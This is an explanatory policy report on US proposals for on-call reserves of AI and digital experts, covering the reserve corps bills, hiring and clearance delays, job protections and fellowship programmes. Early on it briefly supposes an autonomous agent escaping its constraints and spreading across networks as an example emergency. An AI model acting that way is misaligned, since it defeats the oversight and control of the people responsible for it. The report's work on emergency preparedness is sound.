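# Standby reserves of digital and AI experts for government emergencies

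## What a standby reserve is and how one is called up

A standby reserve is a list of people outside government who have agreed to work for it when called and have prepared to do so. Military reserves are the best-known example, but there are civilian ones too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief in the United States, has reservists who temporarily leave their other jobs when a disaster strikes. Several proposals, most of them American, would create similar reserves of software engineers, cybersecurity specialists and AI researchers. The aim is surge capacity, which is the work an organisation can do in a crisis beyond what its permanent staff can handle. Activation is the formal decision to call reservists to work.

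The case for including AI researchers in a reserve is that hiring them after a warning may take longer than the emergency itself. An AI emergency is a sudden event, caused by or centred on an advanced AI system, that requires government to make technical judgments within days or weeks. For instance, thieves might copy a leading company's model, or an autonomous agent might escape its constraints and spread across networks. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams et al., Institute for Law & AI, 2025) finds that most of the people who understand such events work outside government, and that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months.

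On 1 December 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's central personnel agency, briefly published a draft recruitment site for an on-call AI reserve. According to screenshots seen by The Washington Sun and described in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), members would keep their day jobs, advise the Defense Department in emergencies, and need US citizenship and a security clearance. The agency said that staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it reflected a presidential order from the summer.

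### Reservists, employees, contractors and fellows

For most purposes, permanent staff are better than a reserve because they know the agency and are there on the first day. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that keeping hundreds of AI specialists on staff at competitive salaries would cost more than federal budgets could cover and would probably breach legal pay ceilings. They add that AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge tend to be those working at the frontier, few of whom are civil servants.

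A reserve does not replace permanent staff. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body that issued its final report in March 2021, proposed a part-time reserve, but its chapter *Technical Talent in Government* says that part-timers are no substitute for full-time employees. Someone inside government has to know what to ask the reservists and what to do with the answers. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, raised a similar objection to the draft AI reserve, which Wolfram discusses alongside the departure of thousands of technology workers from federal jobs.

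A company under contract owes the government work on terms both sides have already signed. Calling up contractors can be very quick if the contract already exists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping experts on retainer and using umbrella contracts, under which an agency can order specific tasks as needed. A new umbrella contract, however, takes a long time to set up. The NSCAI worried that agencies that rely solely on contractors for digital expertise eventually can't judge what they are buying.

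Fixed-term fellows join full time for a year or two and then leave. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes a current example, the Pentagon's "War Force" of young two-year recruits. Fellows are useful in an emergency because they are already on staff, but a fellowship doesn't provide extra people when a crisis begins.

### From the event to useful work

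Between an event and the first useful hour of a reservist's work lie seven steps.

1. The government learns of the event. With a hurricane this is trivial, but with an AI system the first people to know may be employees of the company that built it. The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reporting, while no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Legislators can write reporting duties in advance. They can't schedule the discovery.

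2. Someone with the authority activates the reserve. The decision has to wait for the event, though the rules for it need not: who decides, on what trigger, for what work. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, make the case for preparing such protocols for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Having rules isn't enough if they are a tangle. The US military reserves have nearly 30 legal duty statuses, which vary with the purpose and funding of the duty and affect pay and benefits, and Schaefer, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reserve Component Duty Status Reform*, report that this complexity makes reservists harder to call up.

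3. Employers release the reservists. Law and prior agreement can settle most of this beforehand. What they can't settle is whether the employer needs the same person for the same emergency, which is a real possibility when the employer is an AI company. Counting that person as available to both is double-counting.

4. An agency appoints them, so that they hold a government post with defined duties. It can do all of this paperwork in advance.

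5. The government clears them to see classified information. This too can happen years ahead, provided the clearance stays current.

6. They receive access and equipment: a badge, a computer, accounts, and in an AI emergency perhaps access to the model itself. An agency can issue the ordinary items early. It may not know in advance which company's system it will need to examine. Even ordinary tools are not a given, to judge by The Business of Government's *Insights from my conversation with Scott Kupor* (2026). Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, where staff had no ChatGPT or similar tools on government devices until a few months before the March 2026 interview.

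7. Someone briefs them. Joint exercises can teach reservists how the agency works and whom to ask. The facts of the emergency have to wait.

The main argument for a reserve is that the two slowest steps, appointment and clearance, are also the two that an agency can finish completely in advance.

### Appointment and the 130-day limit

Ordinary federal hiring takes 101 days on average. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits this into 55 days from the request to hire until a candidate accepts, and another 46 until the first day of work. The official target is 80 days, according to The Business of Government. The expedited routes look no quicker than the average, at three to six months, but AI security specialists are harder to find and vet than most recruits. Unfamiliarity may also play a part, since the Federation of American Scientists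 found that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal year 2024 did not know about the flexibilities open to them.

The US cases repeatedly use special government employee status, which covers people who perform temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. *Special Government Employees*, an archived guide to the status, explains that Congress concluded the government could not get the expertise it needed if experts had to give up their private professional lives for a temporary job. Since 1962, the category has let lawmakers tailor some ethics restrictions to such people. Special government employees are still subject to the ethics laws, unlike independent contractors, who generally are not, and owning shares in an AI company can still create a conflict of interest for them.

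The 130-day limit is half of a full-time working year of 260 days. A reservist who worked five days a week from the start of an emergency would reach it after 26 weeks, which is ample for an event lasting days or weeks but may be too short for a long recovery. Training also counts toward the limit. The NSCAI's proposed reservists would have worked at least 38 days every year, leaving at most 92 for a crisis.

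The status is also easy to mistake for a way of hiring. It determines which ethics rules apply to a person, and the agency still needs a legal authority to bring that person in. O'Brien and colleagues single out three such authorities as promising, each with a gap:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of an outside expert with the expert's home institution, but it excludes for-profit companies, and so excludes the leading AI developers.
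- Expert and consultant appointments can reach people in those companies, but the appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring, allows a wider range of work but has no mechanism for sharing the cost, which matters when private pay is so much higher.

Their own proposal is a corps of special government employees whom the government vets before any crisis. The gaps would remain, but the government would look for ways around them in advance, when nobody is in a hurry.

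### Getting the old job back

Reemployment protection legally requires employers to give reservists their jobs back after service. In the United States, the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA) provides this protection, but Congress wrote it for the uniformed services. FEMA's reservists are civilians, so Congress had to extend the protection to them explicitly through the *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021*, signed in September 2022. *Senate Report 117-44* states that the purpose was to let them keep their full-time jobs while serving as disaster workers. A new reserve of AI experts would presumably need similar legislation, unless it were part of a service that the law already covers.

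The job protection is strong where it applies. According to FEMA's *Employment and Reemployment Protections for Reservists* (2024), it binds all public and private employers of any size. Reservists must give notice, which may be as short as 24 hours, but they don't need permission to leave. The employer can't refuse to take them back because of the timing or length of their absence, and must restore the seniority, status and pay they would have reached had they stayed. After a deployment of up to 30 days, reservists must return for their next regular shift, allowing for travel and eight hours' rest. After 31 to 180 days, they must apply to return within 14 days, and after a longer deployment, within 90 days. They lose the right to return once their deployments add up to more than five years with the same employer.

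Independent contractors get none of this. That gap matters more for AI than for disaster relief, because O'Brien and colleagues count independent researchers among the main pools of AI security talent. The law also covers only the reservist's risk. It doesn't compensate an AI company that loses its best safety engineer during an emergency, and it can't make that engineer want to leave. O'Brien and colleagues expect organisations to resist lending people when their expertise is most valuable in-house.

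### How long a security clearance takes

A Secret clearance gives access to a lower level of classified material than a Top Secret clearance and requires a lighter investigation. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body responsible for federal vetting, publishes current processing times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report's end-to-end times run from when an agency starts collecting an applicant's information to when the decision is recorded, and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports official figures for defence contractors' staff that include every case.

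| Days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| End to end, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| End to end, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 (projected) | 82 | 146 |
| Official end-to-end target | 40 | 75 |
| Contractors' staff, all cases, 2026 | 197 | 243 |
| Preliminary approval to start work, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |

The council groups cases by risk, so the two columns also include some posts of similar sensitivity that need no clearance. The trend is good, with the Top Secret figure at 205 days in the last quarter of 2025. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has reported that data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. The council's main report gives an average of 67 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations, while its *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for the same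 quarter.

For many jobs, a preliminary approval is enough to start work. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of new workers start with one, based on data from roughly half of agencies. However, a preliminary approval doesn't necessarily include permission to read classified files, and an adviser who can't read them may be of little use in a national security crisis. Non-citizens can't get security clearances, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts working in America.

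Clearing people in advance can save months. When a worker who already holds a clearance moves to another part of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, accepting the earlier vetting takes about two days. If an agency starts recruiting on the day an emergency breaks, the averages above suggest that its candidate will accept on day 55 and arrive on day 101. If vetting begins at acceptance, the Top Secret clearance comes through around day 200. This timeline is only a rough guide because it combines averages from different groups of people, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

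Keeping the clearance active takes less work than it used to, because automated record checks have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. But ClearanceJobs reports complaints from contractors that an unresolved alert from these checks can stop a cleared person from moving to a new programme, with no reliable date for a decision. A reservist might discover such an alert on the day of activation.

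### What to ask of any reserve

Existing and proposed reserves differ considerably in how many of these steps they complete in advance. Six questions help distinguish them.

- Who joins? A reserve of former officials, one of students and one of working AI engineers have different skills, and different employers who might want them back.
- What do members owe? This could be a fixed number of days each year, a duty to come when called, or nothing beyond a willingness to pick up the phone.
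- Who may activate it, and for what kind of event?
- How fast does it work? The useful measure is ready capacity: the number of reservists who would be at work, with the right skills, clearance and access, by a given day after activation. It can be far smaller than the membership.
- What does it cost, including the years in which nothing happens?
- Has anyone ever used it? Exercises can test the briefing and the accounts. Only a real activation shows whether employers let people go, and whether the people come.

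## The National Reserve Digital Corps and the bills based on it

The NSCAI first proposed a part-time civilian reserve of technologists in its July 2020 memo *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), and repeated the idea in its final report in March 2021. It called the reserve the National Reserve Digital Corps, but the bills that followed call it the National Digital Reserve Corps. Both names are easy to confuse with the U.S. Digital Corps, an existing federal fellowship that graduated 71 fellows in the summer of 2026, according to *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026).

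### The shortage behind the proposal

In its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) described an alarming shortage of technical talent in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and called it the greatest obstacle to the country being ready for AI by 2025. The shortage went well beyond government. In 2020 the United States had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs, while its universities produced only 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. Some students already received scholarships in return for government service, but too few to make much difference. In the 2020 memo, NSCAI counted an average of 275 graduates a year from the CyberCorps scholarship programme and 315 from the Defense Department's SMART scholarships.

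The commission argued that the biggest obstacle to recruitment was a perception, too often accurate, that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. It considered pay a lesser problem. Its evidence for this view is thin, consisting of a footnote that refers to staff discussions in May 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service. People at both had already chosen to help the government, so they were presumably less sensitive to pay than those who had stayed away. The commission's chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also led the Defense Innovation Board, as Federal News Network noted in 2020.

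The commission concluded from conversations with industry experts and academics that many people would happily work on government projects but wouldn't leave their field to do so, even temporarily. The reserve was meant for these people, since full-time temporary programmes such as the US Digital Service don't suit them. Because part-timers couldn't replace full-time staff, the commission suggested tasks that take a few days or weeks, such as teaching officials about AI, sorting data or advising on how to set up a project. It proposed a digital service academy to train more full-time staff.

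### How the corps would work

Members would be special government employees working at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The minimum is modeled on the usual commitment of a military reservist. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, told reporters this would mean two days a month plus 14 days in the summer.

In the 2020 version, the White House's Office of Management and Budget would start with five teams called nodes, each led by a full-time official. Node leaders would choose their own members and would not have to follow central qualification standards. The office would handle the paperwork and clearances and provide modern development tools. Those tools are the only part of the design that addresses the commission's main complaint about government work. Agencies would pay for members' time, one project at a time.

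The final report instead proposed placing each member in an agency's Digital Corps. Each corps, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, would be permanent and would recruit technologists, manage their careers and set standards for their skills.

The memo was inconsistent about citizenship. It allowed for foreign nationals as members, but it also said every member would be expected to apply for a security clearance, which only citizens can get.

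To attract members, the government would pay up to $50,000 per person for courses, conferences or student loans. It would also offer students full tuition for up to four years in return for five years in the reserve. The scholarships look expensive for part-time work. Five years at 38 days a year is 190 days, or less than nine months of full-time work, on top of three six-week summer internships. The commission put the cost of existing scholarship programmes at about $70,000 per student per year. At that rate, a four-year scholarship would cost $280,000, or nearly $1,500 for each day of reserve service. The scholarships would make more sense if many graduates stayed in the reserve for longer or moved into full-time government jobs.

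The commission asked Congress for $16 million over two years to start the corps. That would have paid for 320 education grants at the full $50,000, with no money left for other expenses.

### What the bills would require

Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican and former Navy cryptologist, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the first bill, H.R. 4818, in July 2021. They tried again with H.R. 162 in January 2023 and H.R. 3855 that June. The main terms of the June version, the *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), are:

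- The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, would run the corps. It would set standards for members' education, qualifications and background checks, and could assign them to any executive agency or to the Postal Service.
- Each member would sign a three-year agreement to serve at least 30 days a year.
- Their pay could not exceed $10,000 a year.
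- The Labor Department would write rules giving members at least the same job protections as military reservists.
- GSA would have six months to issue guidance and a year to begin recruiting.
- The bill authorises $30 million, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The bill keeps most of the obligations in the commission's plan but drops most of the incentives, including the scholarships. GSA may pay for relevant training if it has the money, but the bill doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

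Members who refused an appointment, or failed to do the work, would have to leave the corps and pay a fine equal to what GSA had spent on their training plus the pay they had yet to earn under the agreement. A member on the maximum pay who had to leave after one year, having received $5,000 of training, would owe that $5,000 plus two years' pay, or $25,000 in total. Someone who refused their first appointment could owe $30,000 without having earned anything. The fine would not apply in cases of death or disability, and GSA could waive it in others. It would probably make members more likely to turn up, but it might also deter people from joining, especially those who expect their employer to need them in a crisis.

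The bill would also end an appointment automatically once the member had been a federal employee for 130 of the previous 365 days, even in the middle of an emergency. Under the same rule, GSA couldn't appoint people who had recently left a full-time federal job until enough months had passed. These people are some of the most useful candidates for an emergency, because they already know an agency and may still hold a clearance.

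A conflict-of-interest clause, which was not in the January draft, could cause more trouble in an AI emergency. It would prevent active members from seeing confidential information of commercial value to their private employer. This is reasonable for ordinary procurement work, but if thieves copied an AI company's model, engineers at rival companies would be among the obvious people to call. The model's technical details would be very valuable to their employers, so the clause, read literally, would keep these engineers from seeing the evidence. It would be less of an obstacle to using independent researchers.

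The hiring rules changed too. The commission wanted authority to hire members directly, and the January draft, also titled *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), would have exempted appointments from most competitive hiring rules. The June bill has no such exemption, so GSA would apparently have to follow the ordinary process or find another legal authority. Gonzales kept the June terms a year later in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-36* (2024), his proposal to add the corps to the annual defense bill.

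| | NSCAI memo, July 2020 | H.R. 162 draft, January 2023 | H.R. 3855, June 2023 | Amendment, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Office of Management and Budget | GSA | GSA | GSA |
| Minimum days a year | 38 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hiring | Direct | Exempt from most competitive rules | No exemption | No exemption |
| Conflicts of interest | Members step aside | No specific clause | Bar on commercially valuable information | Same bar |
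| Money | $16 million over two years | $30 million, until fiscal year 2025 | $30 million, until fiscal year 2024 | $30 million, until fiscal year 2026 |

The funding dates in H.R. 3855 don't fit its timetable. Fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023, four months after the bill's introduction, and ended in September 2024. Since GSA had a year from enactment to begin recruiting, the money could easily have expired before the first reservist joined.

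### Why Congress hasn't passed it

The corps has come closest to becoming law as part of larger bills. In 2020, MeriTalk reported that neither the House nor the Senate had put the commission's proposal in its defense bill. Gonzales offered it the next year in *Amendment to Committee Print 117-13* (2021). In 2022 the House included the corps in its fiscal year 2023 defense bill, but the final bill left it out, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose a Federal Reserve Corps for Digital Talent*. It isn't clear why.

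The standalone bills did worse. LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), which tracks H.R. 3855, lists eight Democratic and four Republican sponsors but no action after the day the House sent the bill to two committees.

Coyle (2023) predicted this outcome in *HR 3855 Introduced*, a post on a blog about chemical facility security. He expected the bill to have support in both parties. But neither Gonzales nor any of the six cosponsors at the time sat on the Oversight Committee, which had primary responsibility for the bill, so they probably lacked the influence to get it considered. It was also a bad year to propose new spending, because the House leadership was focused on cuts.

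The 2024 amendment looks like an attempt to get around both problems. It would have attached the corps to the defense bill and taken the $30 million from an existing Defense Department budget for administration. There is no sign that it became law, or that anyone has reintroduced the bill since that Congress ended in January 2025.

This is one commentator's explanation, and nobody in Congress seems to have given an official one. But the House accepted the corps once, which suggests that it has lacked powerful supporters more than it has faced strong opposition. The on-call AI reserve that the Office of Personnel Management briefly advertised in December 2026 apparently rests on a presidential order, so it may not have to wait for Congress in the same way.

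### What 1,000 part-timers add up to

A part-time reserve provides much less labour than the same number of full-time staff. If 1,000 members each work the commission's minimum of 38 days a year, they provide 38,000 days, or about 146 full-time equivalents at 260 working days a year. At the bill's minimum of 30 days, they provide 30,000 days, or about 115 full-time equivalents.

The US Tech Force, a current federal recruitment programme, aims to hire 1,000 fellows a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Matching the work of 1,000 full-time fellows would take roughly 6,800 reservists serving 38 days each, or 8,700 serving 30 days each. The bill's sponsors wanted to address a shortage of public-sector cybersecurity workers, which a government estimate cited by Nextgov put at nearly 40,000 unfilled jobs in April 2022. A thousand reservists serving 30 days each would do the work of about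 0.3% of those jobs.

These are averages over an ordinary year. In an emergency, many members could serve at the same time, and a member who had already served 30 days could serve 100 more before reaching the limit. The averages are more useful for judging whether the corps is worth its running costs.

Paying 1,000 members the maximum would cost $10 million a year, so the $30 million would cover pay for one full three-year term but leave nothing for staff, vetting or training. Many of these other costs depend on the number of people, however few days each of them works. At 30 days a year, it takes nearly nine reservists to supply one full-time equivalent, which could mean nine background checks, nine ethics reviews and nine laptops where a permanent employee needs one of each.

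Members would earn $10,000 for 30 days, or about $333 a day, which is equivalent to a full-time salary of $87,000. Leading AI companies commonly pay engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year. An engineer on $400,000, for example, earns about $1,540 per working day, so the corps would pay them a little over a fifth of their usual rate. The lower pay may not matter much for 30 days a year, particularly if the commission was right that interesting work attracts people more than money does.

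The pay cap would matter more in a long emergency, because it applies to the whole year. A member who served all 130 days would earn at most $77 a day, or less than $10 an hour. The members who served longest would lose the most income unless their employers kept paying them.

### Using the corps in an emergency

The sponsors presented the corps partly as protection against cyberattacks. The Washington Times (2021) described it as a backstop against cyber and ransomware attacks on federal agencies. When introducing the January 2023 bill, Gonzales argued that the government lacked the workforce to combat ransomware, according to *Representatives Robin Kelly, Tony Gonzales Introduce Bill to Form National Digital Reserve* (Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, 2023).

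But most of the duties listed in the bill are routine, such as digital training, sorting data, help with buying technology and guidance on projects. The list also includes cybersecurity services, but without mentioning emergencies. H.R. 3855's only instruction on call-up is for GSA to "activate and deactivate reservists as necessary". It doesn't define what counts as an emergency, how quickly members must report for work, or who gets them if two agencies want the same people. Military reserve duty has a much more detailed legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026) explains that the military's many duty statuses complicate call-up but distinguish voluntary from involuntary service.

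The commission's plan has the same gap. To show how the corps would work, NSCAI imagined a request from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for help with a database and some staff training. The node leader checks the team's workload, then sends four people for 14 days and two people for ten. That makes 76 days of work, the annual minimum for two members. The work would be useful, but it could wait until the right people were free, unlike the response to a stolen AI model.

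To measure the corps's success, the commission wanted Congress to count the technologists taking part each year and collect evaluations from agencies and reservists. These measures would not have shown how quickly members could respond, because a corps could do well on all of them without ever testing a call-up.

The bill also separates joining the corps from getting a government post. Members become active only when GSA appoints them to a temporary position, and the bill doesn't require GSA to do so before an emergency. If GSA waited until one began, the corps would lose one of the main advantages of a reserve. The bill does require GSA to make sure that members obtain and keep the clearances they need.

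Supporters could reply that regular service prepares reservists for emergencies, and this seems to be the best argument for the design. Someone who has worked in an agency for 30 days a year probably has a clearance, a working account and colleagues who know what they are good at, which would remove much of the delay at the start of an emergency. Over three years they would also get 90 days of practice, far more than they would get by putting their name on a list.

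How much it helps depends on where members spend those days. The 2020 memo did not commit them to any one agency, and the bill would let GSA send them almost anywhere in the executive branch. After three years of improving health databases, a member would know how to work in government but might never have met the officials who would handle an AI emergency. The version in the final report is more promising because each member would belong to a particular agency's Digital Corps, even if they also worked elsewhere. The agency would still need to spend some of the 38 days on exercises for AI incidents, which neither the 2020 memo nor the bill requires.

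## The proposed US Digital Service Academy and what was built instead

The National Reserve Digital Corps was meant for people who would serve only part-time. To get more full-time technologists, the NSCAI wanted Congress to found a university, the United States Digital Service Academy, with a first class of about 500 students. Congress never founded it, and the government has instead relied on a scholarship and two fellowship programmes, one of which has put about 500 engineers to work.

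### How the academy would work

NSCAI modeled the proposed academy on the five US military academies. According to the commission, these supply 15 to 20% of each service's new junior officers but a much larger share of its senior leaders, which lets them shape the culture of the whole service. The commission hoped a civilian academy could do the same for government technology.

In the version proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in March 2021, the academy would be an accredited, degree-granting university with both public and private funding. A new independent federal agency would run it, and a board of officials from across government would decide which skills it should teach. Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. The 2020 memo set out their four years:

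- In the first year, students take core courses such as mathematics, computer science and American government, then spend the summer at a private company.
- In the second, they choose a major, apply for a security clearance and do internships at two government agencies.
- In the third, turning up to the first day of class commits them to five years of civilian government service. They spend another summer at a company.
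- In the fourth, they rank the jobs they want, and the academy matches them to agencies' needs.

Graduates would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the main federal pay scale, and could reach GS-11 by the end of the five years. The goal was for all of them to have at least a Secret clearance by graduation. This is one of the plan's best features, because the vetting would happen while they were still studying.

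If 500 students graduated each year and all served their five years, 2,500 would be in service at any time. The two main scholarship programmes together produced about 590 graduates a year, and only about half of the SMART scholarships awarded in 2019 were for digital subjects. On those figures, the academy would have more than doubled the supply of digital graduates who owed the government service.

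### Six to nine years to the first graduate

The 2020 memo allowed two years to find a site, recruit staff, begin accreditation and put up the first buildings. Classes would start at the beginning of year three, so the first students would graduate at the end of year six. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO leads federal tech college initiative* reported that the commission expected graduates in six to seven years, or by 2027.

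By the time of the final report, the estimated opening date had moved later. Federal News Network reported that the first class would enrol three to five years after Congress authorised the academy. With a four-year degree, the first students would graduate seven to nine years after authorisation, or between 2028 and 2030 if Congress had acted in 2021.

Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, was more optimistic. He said the academy might take a year to set up and would help the country become AI-ready by 2025. But even if the academy had opened in 2022, nobody would have graduated before 2026, and until then it could have supplied only interns.

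Even once it was running, the academy would supply regular government staff rather than a reserve. Like fellows, its graduates would already be on staff when an emergency began, so calling on them wouldn't add anyone to the workforce.

Graduates could become reservists only after leaving government. The commission wanted to let them move into the National Reserve Digital Corps once they had completed their five years. Like other former officials, they would probably make very good reservists. But the first of them would be available 11 to 14 years after Congress authorised the academy, or between 2038 and 2041 if it did so at the start of 2027.

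Building a large reserve this way would also take a long time. If half of each class left government after five years, and a fifth of those who left joined the reserve, it would gain 50 members a year. These fractions are guesses, but at that rate the reserve would take 20 years to reach 1,000 members, even if nobody dropped out.

### Objections to the academy

The commission asked for $40 million over two years. In Times Higher Education's *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government* (2020), Philip Altbach, a higher education researcher at Boston College, said this was too little to set up a university. He preferred giving the money to community colleges and worried that the academy would become politicised.

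Altbach was right that $40 million wouldn't pay for a university, but the commission had proposed that sum only for initial administration. The memo called for Congress to pay separately for the land and buildings, and didn't estimate their cost. At the $70,000 per student per year that existing scholarships cost, running the academy with four classes of 500 would cost $140 million a year. Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, seems to have seen money as the main obstacle. He told a House panel in September 2020 that there was "infinite appetite" for the academy if the government could find the funding, according to MeriTalk.

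A second objection is that scholarships at existing universities would do the same job sooner. The commission also asked for $13 million to add 185 of these scholarships a year. It considered running the academy as a network of existing universities. José-Marie Griffiths, a commissioner and president of Dakota State University, told Federal News Network that such a network would have overlapped with the CyberCorps scholarships, and that only a single institution could develop a shared leadership culture.

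So the case for a new campus rests mostly on culture, which is hard to test. The comparison with the military seems weaker than the commission suggested. Military academy graduates can shape their services because the services promote almost entirely from within, so some of today's junior officers will be generals in 30 years. But a software engineer can leave for a private company after five years and often double their pay.

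Agencies might also struggle to make use of the graduates. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) summarises a discussion among federal technology leaders and outside experts, held at the request of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. They thought an academy could help, but raised several practical problems:

- Agencies at their staffing limits couldn't hire the graduates, even with bigger budgets.
- One agency had hired AI staff before it had the projects and technology for them. Most left because they didn't have enough relevant work.
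- One participant said that it took nine months on average to bring a new employee on board.
- Agencies needed people who could lead projects, so master's graduates might be more useful than people with a first degree.

The group also considered federal pay uncompetitive. Two participants said that the lowest grade for digital staff was GS-9, whereas the academy's graduates would have started at GS-7. Griffiths answered that a guaranteed job would attract students who might otherwise choose Stanford or MIT. That might persuade people to enrol, but it wouldn't give them a reason to stay after five years. The commission relied on its other proposals, including technical career tracks and better tools, to keep them, so retention would probably have been poor if Congress had funded only the academy.

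Finally, a four-year course in AI can go out of date before the students finish it. A student who enrolled in September 2022 would have started two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The commission's plan to borrow part-time teachers from technology companies and the summers in industry would both have helped, but neither would have kept graduates up to date during their five years in government.

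### The scholarship that took the academy's name

In December 2022 Congress told the Defense Department to establish a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy". Despite its name, the academy is a scholarship program for students at existing colleges who are taking cyber or digital subjects, including AI (Kamarck and Theohary, 2023, *FY2023 NDAA*). The scholarship lasts up to five years, and recipients owe a year of federal service for each year of funding.

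*DoW Cyber Service Academy Updates* (Smitley, 2026) traces the program to an information security scholarship that Congress authorised in 2000 and has since renamed three times. The latest change, in the following year's defense act, dropped the word "Digital", so it is now the Cyber Service Academy.

The programme is much smaller than the academy the commission proposed. In 2025 it had 75 new scholars and 117 returning ones at 61 colleges. Students owe a period of service as long as their funding, so if intake stays steady and few drop out, the number serving should be similar to the number studying, or about 190.

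It is much faster, though, because undergraduates on four-year courses join for their third or fourth year and can start work within one or two years of winning a scholarship. The scholarship covers full tuition and includes a stipend, which Capitol Technology University's *Scholarship Opportunity Department of War Cyber Service Academy* lists as $29,000 a year for undergraduates and $34,000 for graduate students.

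The Department of War's scholars' handbook (2026) shows how the programme avoids some of the problems that worried GAO's participants. A part of the department must commit to hiring a student before the student gets the award, and it arranges their clearance before their internship or job begins. But students bear much of the risk. Although the handbook guarantees them a job after graduation, they may have to repay the scholarship if their sponsor can't hire them, or if they can't get a clearance and no other suitable post exists.

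The scholarship was still running in 2026, and applications for the autumn closed in February. That summer, 24 scholars worked with the National Security Agency to look for vulnerabilities in AI-enabled space systems, according to the Department of War's *DoW CIO’s Cyber Service Academy Welcomes 24 Elite Scholars to Summer Program* (2026).

### The US Digital Corps

The General Services Administration created the US Digital Corps in 2021 as a two-year fellowship for people early in their technology careers. It took 40 fellows in 2022, 48 in 2023 and 70 in 2024. GSA (2024) reported more than 2,000 applications for the 2024 class, and over 40 of the 70 fellows were to work on AI-related projects.

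The fellowship provides some evidence against the worry about retention. MeriTalk reported that 97% of the first class stayed the full two years, and that 95% of its graduates planned to remain in the civil service. When 71 fellows graduated in July 2026, 87% were continuing in full-time government roles, according to Kuang. These figures come from the agency that runs the programme, and they don't cover what graduates did afterwards. Still, they are impressive for 2026, after a year in which the government cut thousands of technology jobs.

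However, the fellowship seems to have stopped recruiting. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported in May that no new class had started since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. After the July graduation, the Digital Corps probably has very few fellows left.

### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, with a goal of 1,000 people in its first cohort. Members work in agencies for two years and earn between $150,000 and $200,000, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 for Digital Corps fellows in Washington.

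The programme attracted candidates much faster than agencies could hire them. By mid-April 2026 OPM had sent agencies the names of more than 700 people. In late May the programme's director said it had hired about 200 people, of whom only ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). A few days later, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available from the Tech Force, CyberCorps and other recruitment efforts. The delay therefore came more from the agencies than from a lack of applicants, much as GAO's participants had warned five years earlier.

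Hiring then sped up. About 60 recruits had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Less than a year after it was announced, Tech Force had reached half its goal and matched the size of the academy's proposed first class. The recruits replace only a small part of the more than 16,500 people who have left federal IT roles since Trump took office.

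OPM now wants more recruitment drives for particular departments. One is the Pentagon's War Force, which aims to hire hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning and related fields (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

The table compares these programmes with the academy. Its third column assumes that each programme takes the same number of people every year and that everyone serves their full term.

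| | Intake | Term of service | In service at once | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Service Academy | 500 planned | 5 years | 2,500 | Never founded |
| Cyber Service Academy scholarship | 75 in 2025 | 1 year per year of funding | About 190 | Running |
| US Digital Corps | 70 in 2024 | 2 years | 140 | No new class since 2024 |
| US Tech Force | About 500 in its first year | 2 years | 1,000 | At half its first hiring goal |

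### Former fellows as reservists

None of these programmes is a reserve either, but the Tech Force could help fill one much sooner than the academy could have. Its first recruits will finish in spring 2028, and the 500 who had started by mid-November 2026 will all have finished by the end of 2028. OPM doesn't necessarily expect them to stay in government. If a tenth of them agreed to remain on call, there would be 50 reservists about a decade before the academy could supply any, even if Congress authorised it now.

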